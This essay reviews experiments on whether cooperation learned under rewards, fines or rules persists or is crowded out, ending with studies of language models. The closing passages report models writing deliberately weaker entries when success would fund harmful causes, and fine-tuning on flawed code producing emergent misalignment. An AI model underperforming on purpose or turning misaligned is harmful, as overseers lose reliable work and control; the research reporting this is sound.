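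This pattern supports only part of the hypothesis. As predicted, the earlier games affected the more reflective people less, but these people weren't especially selfish. After the uncooperative games, they gave more than the others. The result is suggestive at best, because the study included only 31 of these more reflective people and did not manipulate how reflective people were.

A rival explanation is that the games changed what people expected of others. People who had played the cooperative games expected a trusted partner to return 48 units on average, compared with 33 for the other group. Someone who expects others to cooperate may cooperate without having become more generous.

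Expectations about a partner's next move can't directly explain giving in the dictator game, because the partner makes no move. They could still matter indirectly if people prefer to give to those they believe are generous. To reduce that possibility, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version with 237 Americans. Each player met either four partners who played tit-for-tat or four who always defected, then divided 80 cents with a stranger who had not taken part in the earlier games and would receive nothing else. Players gave 27.4% after meeting the tit-for-tat partners and 16.5% after meeting the defectors.

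This makes it unlikely that beliefs about the recipient explain the whole effect. But people in the cooperative games had also received better treatment from their partners and may have passed it on. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a habit of doing what pays.

### Time pressure

If cooperation is an automatic response, making people decide quickly should increase it. This prediction has not held up well. Several separate experiments on time pressure found no effect, although more deliberation led to less cooperation in Rand's meta-analysis of 51 experiments that encouraged either intuition or deliberation (cited in Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017, *From good institutions to good norms*).

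In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 replications of one of the original experiments, in which people had to decide either within ten seconds or after at least ten seconds. When they counted everyone assigned to each condition, the hurried group contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the delayed group. When they counted only people who had kept to the time limits, as the original analysis did, the hurried group contributed about 10 points more. The comparison that includes everyone is more reliable, because people who manage to decide within ten seconds may differ from those who don't, and it shows essentially no effect of time pressure.

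*Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) reports that extreme time pressure favors self-regarding choices. It suggests this happens because people have to recognize that a strange laboratory game is similar to daily life before they can apply a rule from daily life to it, and recognizing this may take some thought.

Where people live may also matter. *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative decision-making* found that encouraging intuition had no effect on people who were new to lab experiments and lived in a non-cooperative setting. That fits the hypothesis, since they would have had less chance to learn that cooperation benefits them. But under time pressure, people with experience of such experiments cooperated more than newcomers, which is harder to explain if people learn selfishness in the laboratory.

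The failed replications weaken the claim that quick decisions are naturally cooperative, but not the evidence of carry-over, because Peysakhovich and Rand did not put anyone under time pressure. It remains uncertain whether deliberation is what limits carry-over.

### Punishment by a central authority

Stagnaro and colleagues tested whether the effects of rules imposed from above carry over as those of repeated games do. They put 516 Americans into groups of three for ten rounds of a public goods game. Each person had 140 points per round, and each point contributed returned 0.4 or 0.5 points to every member. In most groups, an inspector checked each player with a probability of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% and took 1.5 points for every point held back.

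These fines were too small to make contributing profitable. Even with a 20% chance of inspection, holding back a point cost an average of 0.3 points in fines and saved at least 0.5. Yet people contributed 83% of their points with inspections and 46% without, and they contributed about as much with a 5% chance of inspection as with a 20% chance. People may have learned from the rule what they were supposed to do, or they may have overestimated the risk of a fine.

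Afterwards, people who had played under inspection gave 32.4% to a new partner in a dictator game, while the control group gave 25.3%. The control group is a more useful comparison than a group trained to defect, but it isn't neutral either, because its members had played ten rounds with no protection against free riders.

The carry-over may have faded within a single intervening task, although the test for an order effect was inconclusive. Everyone played both the dictator game and a game in which they could pay to punish someone who had taken money from a third person. When the dictator game came first, participants gave 36.8% with earlier inspections and 25.2% without. When it came second, they gave 28.1% and 25.5%, a difference too small to be reliable.

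Earlier inspections did not clearly change how much people spent on punishment. Stagnaro and colleagues take this as support for the social heuristics hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, only cooperation should have become a habit, because the inspections had rewarded cooperation but not punishment. If people had instead come to see cooperation as a social norm, they should also have punished violations more.

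But Peysakhovich and Rand did find more punishment after cooperative games in a separate experiment with 122 people. Players had 20 units they could spend on punishing someone who had been completely selfish toward a third person. They spent about 9 after cooperative games and 7 after uncooperative ones. Peysakhovich and Rand interpreted this as a sign that people had absorbed a norm. The two results may differ because the earlier games differed, and they don't show exactly what people learned.

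### Enforcement in one game and contributions in another

While an incentive is in force, it can also affect behavior it doesn't cover. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, had 272 people play two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds, in fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 points per game, and each point contributed returned half a point to every member. Some groups had a rule in one of the games that anyone who contributed less than the full 20 points lost all earnings from that game for the round. In other groups, the members voted every round on the minimum contribution to that game, and the lowest vote won. A third set of groups had no rule in either game and served as a baseline.

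| | Rule imposed | Rule chosen by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contribution in the game with the rule | 11.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Extra contribution in the other game | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Carry-over as a share of the direct effect | 30% | 38% |

Contributions in the unregulated game increased mainly because people who would have contributed something anyway gave more. With a rule imposed in the other game, 78% of decisions in the unregulated game were positive contributions, compared with 76% without any rule. The average positive contribution was 15.6 points, compared with 11.5 without a rule.

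The carry-over grew over time under the voted rule. Groups voted for low minimums at first and higher ones later. The carry-over also grew when Engl and colleagues imposed the same rising minimum on other groups without a vote, so choosing the rule did not cause the growth.

These percentages measure how far the effect of a rule spreads while the rule is in force. To measure how much of the effect remains after the rule ends, the researchers had everyone play a single game without a rule, first with the same group and then with strangers. They also asked people what they expected others to contribute, and how much they would contribute themselves for each possible average contribution by the others. The answers to the last question separate a person's willingness to cooperate from their expectations about others, which the dictator game can do only indirectly.

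Both were higher among people who had experienced a rule, even toward strangers. Actual contributions in a game with strangers were clearly higher after the voted rule, but the increase after the imposed rule could have been chance. The habit and expectation accounts therefore both seem partly right.

Engl and colleagues also measured contributions before the main games began. By the end, contributions had fallen in the groups without a rule and had not clearly changed in the groups with one. So the rules seem to have preserved the cooperation people started with rather than added to it. The version Engl, Riedl and Weber published in 2021 reaches the same general conclusion about preferences and expectations.

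### After fines and rewards end

In Lefebvre and Stenger's experiment, people played another 15 rounds with the same group after the incentive ended. Besides the monetary rewards described earlier, the researchers tested fines, which cost the recipient four times as much as they cost the person imposing them, and points that expressed approval or disapproval but had no monetary value. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

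| Incentive in rounds 1–15 | Rounds 11–15 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–25 | Rounds 26–30 | Fall per round after the incentive ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Fines | 14.3 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 0.33 |
| Disapproval | 11.4 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.40 |
| Monetary rewards | 13.6 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 0.51 |
| Approval | 14.6 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 0.62 |

The last column is the difference between the averages for rounds 16–20 and 26–30, divided by ten. Contributions fell faster in every group that had had an incentive than in the untreated groups, partly because they started from a higher level. In groups that had had rewards, approval or disapproval, the lead over the untreated groups shrank by more than half during those ten rounds, but in groups that had had fines it shrank by only about a fifth, from 6.9 to 5.4 tokens. None of the averages dropped below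 that of the untreated groups, although crowding out might have caused such a drop.

Lefebvre and Stenger nevertheless conclude in their summary that rewards have much stronger lasting effects than sanctions. The averages support this for disapproval but not for fines, which left the highest contributions at the end. Part of their evidence is that people who had received many rewards tended to contribute more later, while people who had received heavy fines tended to contribute less. They call the effect of rewards "delayed reciprocity." But people who received many rewards had usually been generous all along, and many of those fined had been free riders, so much of the pattern could reflect differences that existed before the incentives.

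Players knew from the beginning when the incentive would end. The researchers also tried monetary rewards lasting 10 or 20 rounds instead of 15, and contributions again stayed above the baseline after the rewards stopped. When players did not know how many unrewarded rounds were left, the remaining difference from the baseline was no longer statistically clear. Each of these conditions had only 20 players, in five groups, so they are weak evidence on whether longer training makes cooperation last longer.

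Some of the cooperation after round 15 may also come from the fresh-start effect, which would raise contributions for a few rounds, and only in the treated groups. The slow decline under fines is therefore the best evidence of persistence in this experiment, but the exact size of the carry-over is uncertain.

### Unlearning

If daily life teaches people to cooperate, spending time where cooperation isn't rewarded should make them cooperate less. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*. According to Medical Xpress' *Is big-city living eroding our nice instinct?* (2018), 200 volunteers came to the laboratory twice, about a month apart, and made private decisions about sharing money with strangers and a charity. On the first visit, they split windfalls fairly and gave about half their earnings to charity.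 On the second, they shared about 20% less.

Cooperation fell only in tasks where it could not benefit the person cooperating. Where it could still benefit them, people were as cooperative as before, so a general loss of goodwill or boredom with the experiment is an unlikely explanation. People seem to have learned when generosity brings a return, and to have remembered it for a month.

Even so, most of the generosity remained after a first visit in which it had earned nothing. In *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, McAuliffe asks whether those who still shared cared more about being generous or were just slower to learn, and leaves open whether the others had formed a new habit or had thought more carefully about the decision.

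*The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* reports an earlier experiment in which giving fell much more when 129 economics students played a dictator game again after seven months. In between, the students took the same course, where they got to know one another and studied economics, so the game itself may not have taught them to give less.

People adjust much faster when they keep playing and see the results. The 168 people who played long and short repeated games had 25 rounds of each. The payoffs stayed the same, and only the chance of another round changed, from 7/8 to 1/8 or the reverse. When the games became short, cooperation fell from 48% in the last long round to 40% in the next one, then declined quickly as people met new partners. When the games became long, cooperation rose from 18% to 55% in one round.

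The 40% may reflect a habit from ordinary life rather than carry-over from the long games, because people who began the session with short games started out just as cooperative. Over all the short games, people who had played the long ones first cooperated less than those who hadn't, perhaps because the contrast made it more obvious that cooperation no longer paid. In this experiment at least, practice at profitable cooperation did not make people less likely to defect later.

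Other experiments come closer to a true payoff reversal. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two. Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs partway through so that repetition could no longer support cooperation, and Duffy and Ochs replaced fixed partners with random ones. In both experiments, cooperation dropped sharply at the change. It was somewhat higher in the first decision afterwards than in later ones, then decayed to a very low level.

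Cooperation learned under an incentive is easiest to detect afterwards when people make a single decision without feedback. It fades within a few games once they experience the new payoffs with changing partners. It lasted longer in Lefebvre and Stenger's public goods games, probably because the groups stayed together. Many people contribute when others do, so contributions that began under the incentive can prompt more for a while after it ends, even though each one costs the contributor money.

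None of the experiments that first rewarded cooperation followed people beyond the same session, and Peysakhovich and Rand did not vary how long people spent in each environment. We therefore do not know whether a year under rules that reward cooperation would leave a more lasting habit than 20 minutes. They argue that even brief carry-over can matter outside the laboratory, because people return every day to workplaces and towns that reward cooperation, which renews the habit before an occasional anonymous encounter can weaken it. And where mutual cooperation is stable, as in the Stag Hunt, a short period of leftover cooperation may be enough to establish it.

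## When rewards weaken the motive they were meant to support

Cooperation that begins under an incentive can outlast it for a while, but an incentive can also leave people less willing to cooperate than if nobody had ever paid or fined them. Psychologists usually study this effect, called crowding out, by comparing rewarded and unrewarded people after the reward ends, while economists usually compare them when the reward is still on offer, as Promberger and Marteau explain in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013).

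Only a comparison made after the reward ends can show whether the original motive survived. If a blood bank starts offering cash and its donors stay away, they may return once it withdraws the offer. If they don't, the offer has done lasting damage.

### Why a reward might backfire

People partly work out what they care about from what they do. Someone who helps a neighbor for nothing has reason to think they like helping, but someone who gets $20 for it may decide they did it for the money. Psychologists call this overjustification. When the money stops, the person no longer has what they saw as their reason for helping, and may help less than they did before they were paid.

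A reward can also feel like an attempt at control. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) traces this idea to the psychologist de Charms, who contrasted people who feel they originate their own actions with people who feel like pawns. On this account, payment weakens motivation when it makes people feel bought, while praise that makes them feel capable does not.

Incentives also convey information. In a survey that Promberger and Marteau cite, the share of people willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby dropped from about 50% to 25% when the question included compensation. The offer may have made the site seem more dangerous, and withdrawing the offer would not undo that impression.

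Finally, giving without pay earns people a reputation for generosity, and payment can undermine that reputation. If a blood bank pays $50, onlookers can't tell generous donors from those who need the money. This effect should end when the payment does, because giving is then a clear sign of generosity again.

### Deci's puzzles

The psychologist Edward Deci published the founding experiments in 1971. In the first, 24 people came to the laboratory three times to work on SOMA puzzles, which involve fitting blocks together to match a drawing. In the middle of the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. People could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while an observer secretly recorded how long they spent on the puzzles. In this free-choice measure, time spent on a task when nobody seems to be watching and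 nothing is at stake counts as a sign of intrinsic motivation.

Deci paid neither group in the first session. In the second, he paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved and did not mention money to the other. In the third, he told the paid group that the budget had covered payment for only one session. Free-choice time fell in both groups between the first and third sessions, but it fell more in the paid group.

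Deci took a measurement before the reward and included an unpaid control group, but the sample was tiny, and Ryan and colleagues describe the result as only marginally significant.

Deci's second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four wrote headlines. He paid one team 50 cents per headline for three weeks, then said the money had run out. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved after the payments stopped. Each condition had only one team, so any other difference between the teams could explain this result. The third experiment repeated the puzzle design with praise instead of money. Free-choice time fell in the control group but held steady in the praised group.

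A drop after payment ends may have causes other than loss of interest. People may be disappointed at having just lost their pay, or tired of puzzles after working hard at them for a dollar apiece, and either reaction could be temporary.

### The dispute over the psychological evidence

In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled experiments of this kind and concluded that the harmful effects of rewards were limited and easy to prevent. In *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies and concluded that the harm was widespread. The table shows their estimates of d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups measured in standard deviations.

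| Reward | Free-choice behavior | Self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For performing well | −0.28 | No clear effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

A d of −0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people spend more time on a task than the average rewarded person, if time spent follows a bell curve. Tangible rewards tended to weaken motivation more in children than in college students.

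Rewards reduced how much people did an activity more than how much they said they enjoyed it. If the whole effect were a loss of interest, the two drops would probably be closer in size, so disappointment or fatigue may account for part of the drop in behavior.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) answered with another meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, and called the negative effect a myth in its subtitle.

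Much of the disagreement is about which experiments to include in the average. Promberger and Marteau point out that rewards do no harm, and may even help, when the task is dull. If rewards had an effect of −0.4 on interesting tasks and none on dull ones, the average over equal numbers of both would be −0.2. Cameron and Pierce wanted to include the dull tasks, but Deci and his coauthors replied that the theory had only ever been about tasks people already enjoy.

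A reward can crowd out a motive only if the person already had that motive. This narrower claim is more useful for judging whether cooperation learned for reward survives. Results from dull tasks are weaker evidence for it than they look, because people who hardly do a task before the reward can't do much less of it afterwards.

Promberger and Marteau also report that unexpected rewards do no harm. This fits the overjustification account, since people who didn't know about a reward can't conclude that they were working for it. It is also evidence against the explanation that people tire from working for the money, but not against the explanation that they are disappointed when the reward stops, because people who never expected a reward have less reason to miss it.

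All of these averages may be too large. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) report in *Financial Incentives and Performance* that none of the psychologists' meta-analyses corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. They also cite a survey of 82 papers on related questions in which the median experiment had only 15 people in each condition. Experiments that small produce a statistically significant result mainly when they happen to overestimate the effect.

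### A model of paid generosity

Puzzles benefit nobody else, so they leave out the good name that people earn by giving. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a model around it. In their model, a person chooses how much to give, a, to make the following total as large as possible:

(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + μ_a × E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y × E(v_y | a, y).

| Term | Meaning |
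|---|---|
| v_a × a | The satisfaction of giving, where v_a is the person's generosity |
| v_y × y × a | The value of the reward, where y is the payment per unit given and v_y is how much the person cares about money |
| C(a) | The cost of giving, such as time or effort |
| μ_a × E(v_a \| a, y) | The benefit of looking generous: observers' estimate of the person's generosity, given the gift and the payment, times the weight the person puts on it |
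| μ_y × E(v_y \| a, y) | The cost of looking greedy, worked out in the same way |

Both weights grow when more people can see the gift. The observer can also be the giver, looking back later and trying to remember what kind of person they are. Under this interpretation, the equation formalizes overjustification.

Observers can see what a person gives and is paid for giving, but not the motive. They can attribute a large unpaid gift only to generosity or the wish to look generous. Payment adds love of money as a possible motive, so giving more improves the person's reputation less.

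To see how this can lower giving, let C(a) = ka²/2, let generosity and love of money vary independently along bell curves, and suppose that nobody minds looking greedy (μ_y = 0). Average giving is then

(average v_a + average v_y × y) / k + μ_a / (1 + θ²y²),

where θ is how much people differ in their love of money, relative to how much they differ in generosity. The next table uses one of the cases that Bénabou and Tirole plotted, with k = 1, average v_a = 4, average v_y = 1, θ = 0.2 and μ_a = 12.

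| Payment y | Giving from generosity and pay | Giving for the sake of image | Average giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 14 | 2.4 | 16.4 |

A payment of 5 adds 5 units of giving directly but removes 6 by spoiling the giver's image, so giving falls from 16 to 15. In this example, any payment between about 2.7 and 9.3 leads to less giving than no payment would. A very small payment doesn't reduce giving here, but it would if people cared enough about not looking greedy.

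In this model, each person's generosity, v_a, is fixed, and each choice depends only on the current payment. If the payment of 5 ends, giving returns to 16. The model therefore explains why giving might fall while a reward is in place, but not why it would stay low after the reward ends.

### Less giving while the reward lasts

Recycling in Sweden matches the prediction in the table. Swedish shoppers pay a deposit on each drink can and get it back when they return the can. When the central bank withdrew the half-krona coin, manufacturers had to raise the deposit gradually from half a krona to one krona, and the change happened faster in some stores than in others. *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour* describes data on 27 million acts of recycling at 485 stores over 42 months.

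As the average customer's expected refund rose from 9 to 18 kronor, recycling increased, decreased, then increased again. The decrease was equivalent to 89 million cans a year nationwide. This was not a randomized experiment, and a deposit is an odd kind of reward because customers get back their own money. But few other studies have observed so many levels of reward.

Experiments have randomly varied whether students were paid to collect for charity. In one that Gneezy and Rustichini published in 2000, schoolchildren collected less when they earned a share of the donations. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) reports a larger version with 245 pairs of high school students. Some pairs earned 1% of what they collected, some earned 10% and some earned nothing. For others, the researchers stressed the task's importance and offered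 public recognition instead of money.

Pairs paid 1% collected less than unpaid pairs, as in the original experiment, and pairs given recognition collected the most. The researchers told the students that their pay did not come out of the donations, so the students had no reason to hold back for the charity's sake. The result for recognition fits the image model, because recognition makes generosity more visible without offering another explanation for it. The experiment does not show how much the students would have collected later without pay.

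Blood donation is the classic case. In 1970 the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying donors would drive away people who gave out of altruism. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson in which 238 people could volunteer to join a donor program.

| Offer | Women who volunteered | Men who volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| About $7 | 30% | 37% |
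| About $7, which the donor could pass on to charity | 53% | 33% |

Payment deterred many women, but letting them give it away removed this effect. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that looking caring matters more to women, which would make μ_a larger for them. The men's increase was not statistically significant, and with an average of about 40 people per table cell, even the women's percentages are imprecise.

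Evidence from real blood drives is more favorable to rewards. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reviews studies from several countries in which T-shirts, gift cards or time off work increased donations without attracting more unsuitable donors. It argues that many of the negative findings come from people who answered hypothetical questions or knew researchers were watching, and who may have wanted to look unselfish. But if people give less when offered a reward because someone is watching, that is the image effect itself, and people often give in front of others outside the laboratory too.

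Rewards at one blood drive also drew donors away from neighboring drives and led some people to change when they gave, so the total gain was smaller than the gain at the drives with rewards.

Financial incentives seem to have surprisingly little effect on performance across many kinds of tasks. Cala and colleagues collected 1,568 estimates of this effect from 44 economics papers, covering school grades, work, games and charitable acts, among others. Converted to partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1, the estimates averaged 0.046, and most of the corrections for publication bias lowered that to about 0.02. At that size, incentives account for about 0.04% of the variation in performance that other factors leave unexplained. One of their models implies that clearly positive results were almost three times as likely to be published as unclear ones.

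Only laboratory experiments still showed an effect after the full set of corrections, at about 0.07. For charitable acts, the average effect was 0.035 even before correction, so the optimism about blood donors may partly reflect which studies were published.

An average near zero could mean that crowding out canceled most of the direct effect of the money, that people paid little attention to the money, or that thinking about it distracted them from the task. Cala and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They also studied how incentives affect performance, not what remains once the incentives end.

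*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) combines findings on more than 212,000 people at school, at work and in physical activities. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better with or without incentives, but this link was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance. Such incentives may have crowded out intrinsic motivation, or they may have led even people who disliked the task to work, which would weaken the link without reducing anyone's motivation.

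### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence of lasting damage comes from fines. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they canceled it without explanation. The other four centers never had a fine. The table gives the average weekly number of late pickups per center, calculated from the researchers' counts.

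| Weeks | Centers with a fine | Centers without a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 13–16, last weeks of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled under the fine and stayed at almost the same level for at least four weeks after it ended.

The nature of the damage is less clear. In the popular interpretation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarize, the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy and crowded out their sense of obligation. The price was also reasonable, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

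Gneezy and Rustichini prefer an explanation based on information. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often. A center might even have refused to keep the child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after it was canceled. This would also explain why lateness grew over several weeks, as parents tried coming late more often and found that nothing happened beyond the fine.

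If that is right, the parents lost a fear rather than a motive. Both explanations predict that lateness will stay high after the fine ends, so the experiment's results fit either one. The experiment also doesn't show what happens to cooperation that an incentive has produced, because the fine never made parents more punctual. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have worked.

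*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the experiment with ten centers and recorded each family separately. Lateness again rose under a fine of 10 shekels, but this time it was significantly higher after the fine than during it. Ending the fine may not have caused that difference. If lateness built up gradually, as it had in the first experiment, the early weeks would lower the average for the period with the fine. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

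### After other rewards end

*Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) tests the motive to help more directly. In the experiment, some toddlers received a material reward for helping an adult, some received praise and the rest received nothing. All the children then had further chances to help without a reward. Those who had received material rewards helped less often than either of the other groups.

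Children of that age help with little prompting and probably don't worry much about their reputation, so the image model does not explain this result well. They may have come to expect a reward and lost interest when none came. A single session can't show whether their willingness to help would have recovered.

Longer studies of adults have mostly found no such damage. According to IZA World of Labor, blood donors gave no less after a reward ended than they had before it began. In rural India, a program that monitored teachers' attendance and paid them for it reduced absences during the program and afterwards. But Promberger and Marteau cite a systematic review of blood donation that found no crowding out while rewards were in place and too few follow-up studies to judge what happened later.

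Researchers have followed health programs for longer. In a review of 19 studies, financial incentives helped smokers quit while the payments lasted, but afterwards quit rates did not differ from those in the control groups. In the largest of those studies, however, people who had been paid were still more likely to have quit at a follow-up after 15 months. Nine trials of payments for weight loss also found no difference at follow-up. College students paid to go to the gym went more often than the control group after the payments ended, and children who had earned stickers for tasting a vegetable ate more of it up to three months later. In most of these trials the benefit of the incentive faded, but there was no sign of crowding out.

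### When people already have mixed motives

Health may be a special case because people rarely exercise or give up smoking purely for its own sake. Promberger and Marteau argue that such behavior never counts as highly intrinsic in the psychologists' sense, since people also want to be fit or attractive. *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, a 2025 paper, similarly argues that incentives do not crowd out the wish to help others when people already act from mixed motives.

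Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests one way this could work. Suppose an act already brings a private benefit worth 10, as a vaccination might by protecting the person who gets it, and people value this benefit as they value money. In the earlier example, they then give 16.4 units before any payment, instead of 16. Only 2.4 of those units are for the sake of image, because the private benefit already makes the act weaker evidence of generosity. An added payment of 5 reduces that part to 1.2 but raises the total to 20.2. Without the private benefit, the same payment lowered giving from 16 to 15.

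Payments for conservation offer a partial test, since protecting a forest or fishery sometimes benefits its users and sometimes mainly benefits others. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation on average, and ending them did not crowd it out.

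The payments worked better where local users benefited from conservation than where third parties did. After the payments ended, there was no systematic difference in crowding out between the two settings. If mixed motives protect people from lasting damage, we would expect more damage where users had nothing to gain themselves. But there was little sign of damage in either setting, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the argument.

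Participants made these decisions in an experiment, and Vorlaufer and colleagues doubt how far the results apply to real programs. A landowner who has lost several years of income from conservation may react differently from a participant who has lost a payment in a game. Judging by the real programs that Winkler-Schor and Brauer reviewed, the gains are more likely to disappear than conservation is to fall below its starting level.

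## Whether rewards can crowd out motives in machine learners

Rewards can crowd out a person's motive only if the person had the motive before the reward and the reward changes what they infer about why they act. A small network trained from scratch has no earlier motive to lose. The players in Baumann and colleagues' experiment sometimes cooperated from the start, but only because the researchers had set their starting odds of cooperating. Crowding out is more plausible in a pretrained language model. GPT-4o nearly always contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game when it answered immediately, although they had not rewarded it for contributing. A model could have a motive and lose it if "motive" means a tendency that shapes behavior without an outside reward, whether or not the model feels anything.

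Ordinary reward learning gives no reason to expect such a loss. In the earlier calculation with a fixed reference model, a model whose reward ends returns to the cooperation level of a copy that was never rewarded, and no lower. Crowding out would need something more, such as training that changes what the model learns about when or why to cooperate.

### Offers of money, threats and discouragement

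In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to incentives stated in a prompt. They gave five models 1,305 tasks, such as explaining code or counting to a billion, and asked the models to rate their motivation for each from 0 to 100. They then added one of ten short texts before the task. Some texts promised money, appealed to a larger purpose or threatened punishment, and two called the task futile or meaningless.

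In one experiment, the models had to choose between two tasks, only one of which carried the added text. The table shows how often they picked that task. Without any added text, the rate was close to 50% for every model.

| Model | $1,000 reward | Punishment | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
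| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |

Every model was more likely to pick a task if it offered money and less likely if it was futile. The threat of punishment made GPT-4o slightly less likely to pick the task and made no difference to Mistral 7B. The researchers stopped the models once they had named their choice, so none of them began the work.

When the models did the work, the positive texts had much less consistent effects. Promises of money and appeals to purpose raised the motivation ratings, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated effort or results higher only for some combinations of model and text. In every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the threat of losing money raised ratings, effort and performance more than the promise of gaining it. The discouraging texts lowered effort and performance in all five models. The models may have been obeying the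 text rather than losing motivation, since the futility text told them there was no point in trying hard.

None of this looks like crowding out, but the overall rating could hide it. A person offered $1,000 to solve puzzles may be more eager to start but find the puzzles less interesting. Nahum and colleagues also had the models rate their interest separately under each text and published the data, so someone could check whether interest falls when money is offered.

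### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A promise of $1,000 may be a weak incentive for a model that cannot spend it, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered each model outcomes it had already favored. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of one nationality or saving 60 giant pandas, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices.

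The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations from Chinese and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The next table gives the share of decided comparisons that the first version won, averaged over models and tasks.

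| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranked high | Funding for a children's hospital, the same for all models | 48.6% |
| Hospital funding plus an instruction to make a strong effort | Hospital funding alone | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
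| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome had no clear effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to make an effort improved the work in 25, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. Larger differences in preference did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The models wrote worse entries when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and that training may explain why these consequences affected the entries when the models' own rankings did not.

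In both studies, a model's choices were a poor guide to how well it worked. A model that picks "cooperate" in a questionnaire may therefore have no tendency that carries over to its other work, and so no earlier motive for a reward to crowd out.

Neither study could have detected lasting crowding out, because both varied prompts without changing the models' weights, and neither tested a model after withdrawing an offer it had worked under. A promise of reward in a prompt affects behavior only if the model responds to the text, whereas a training reward changes the weights whether or not the model would have chosen that reward.

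### Training with a reason in the prompt

The closest evidence from training comes from inoculation prompting, a technique that two groups introduced in October 2025. When training data would teach a model something developers don't want, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior during training, then remove it afterwards. The model still does what the data shows, but the instruction supplies a reason for that behavior.

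In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, often still in capitals. When trained without that instruction, it learned to use both Spanish and capitals.

They also trained models on computer code with hidden security flaws. This training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Describing the assistant as malicious and evil during training nearly eliminated the effect, and so did a prompt saying that its code often contained subtle errors. A control prompt with almost the same wording but no mention of errors did not help, so the content of the reason mattered, not just the extra text.

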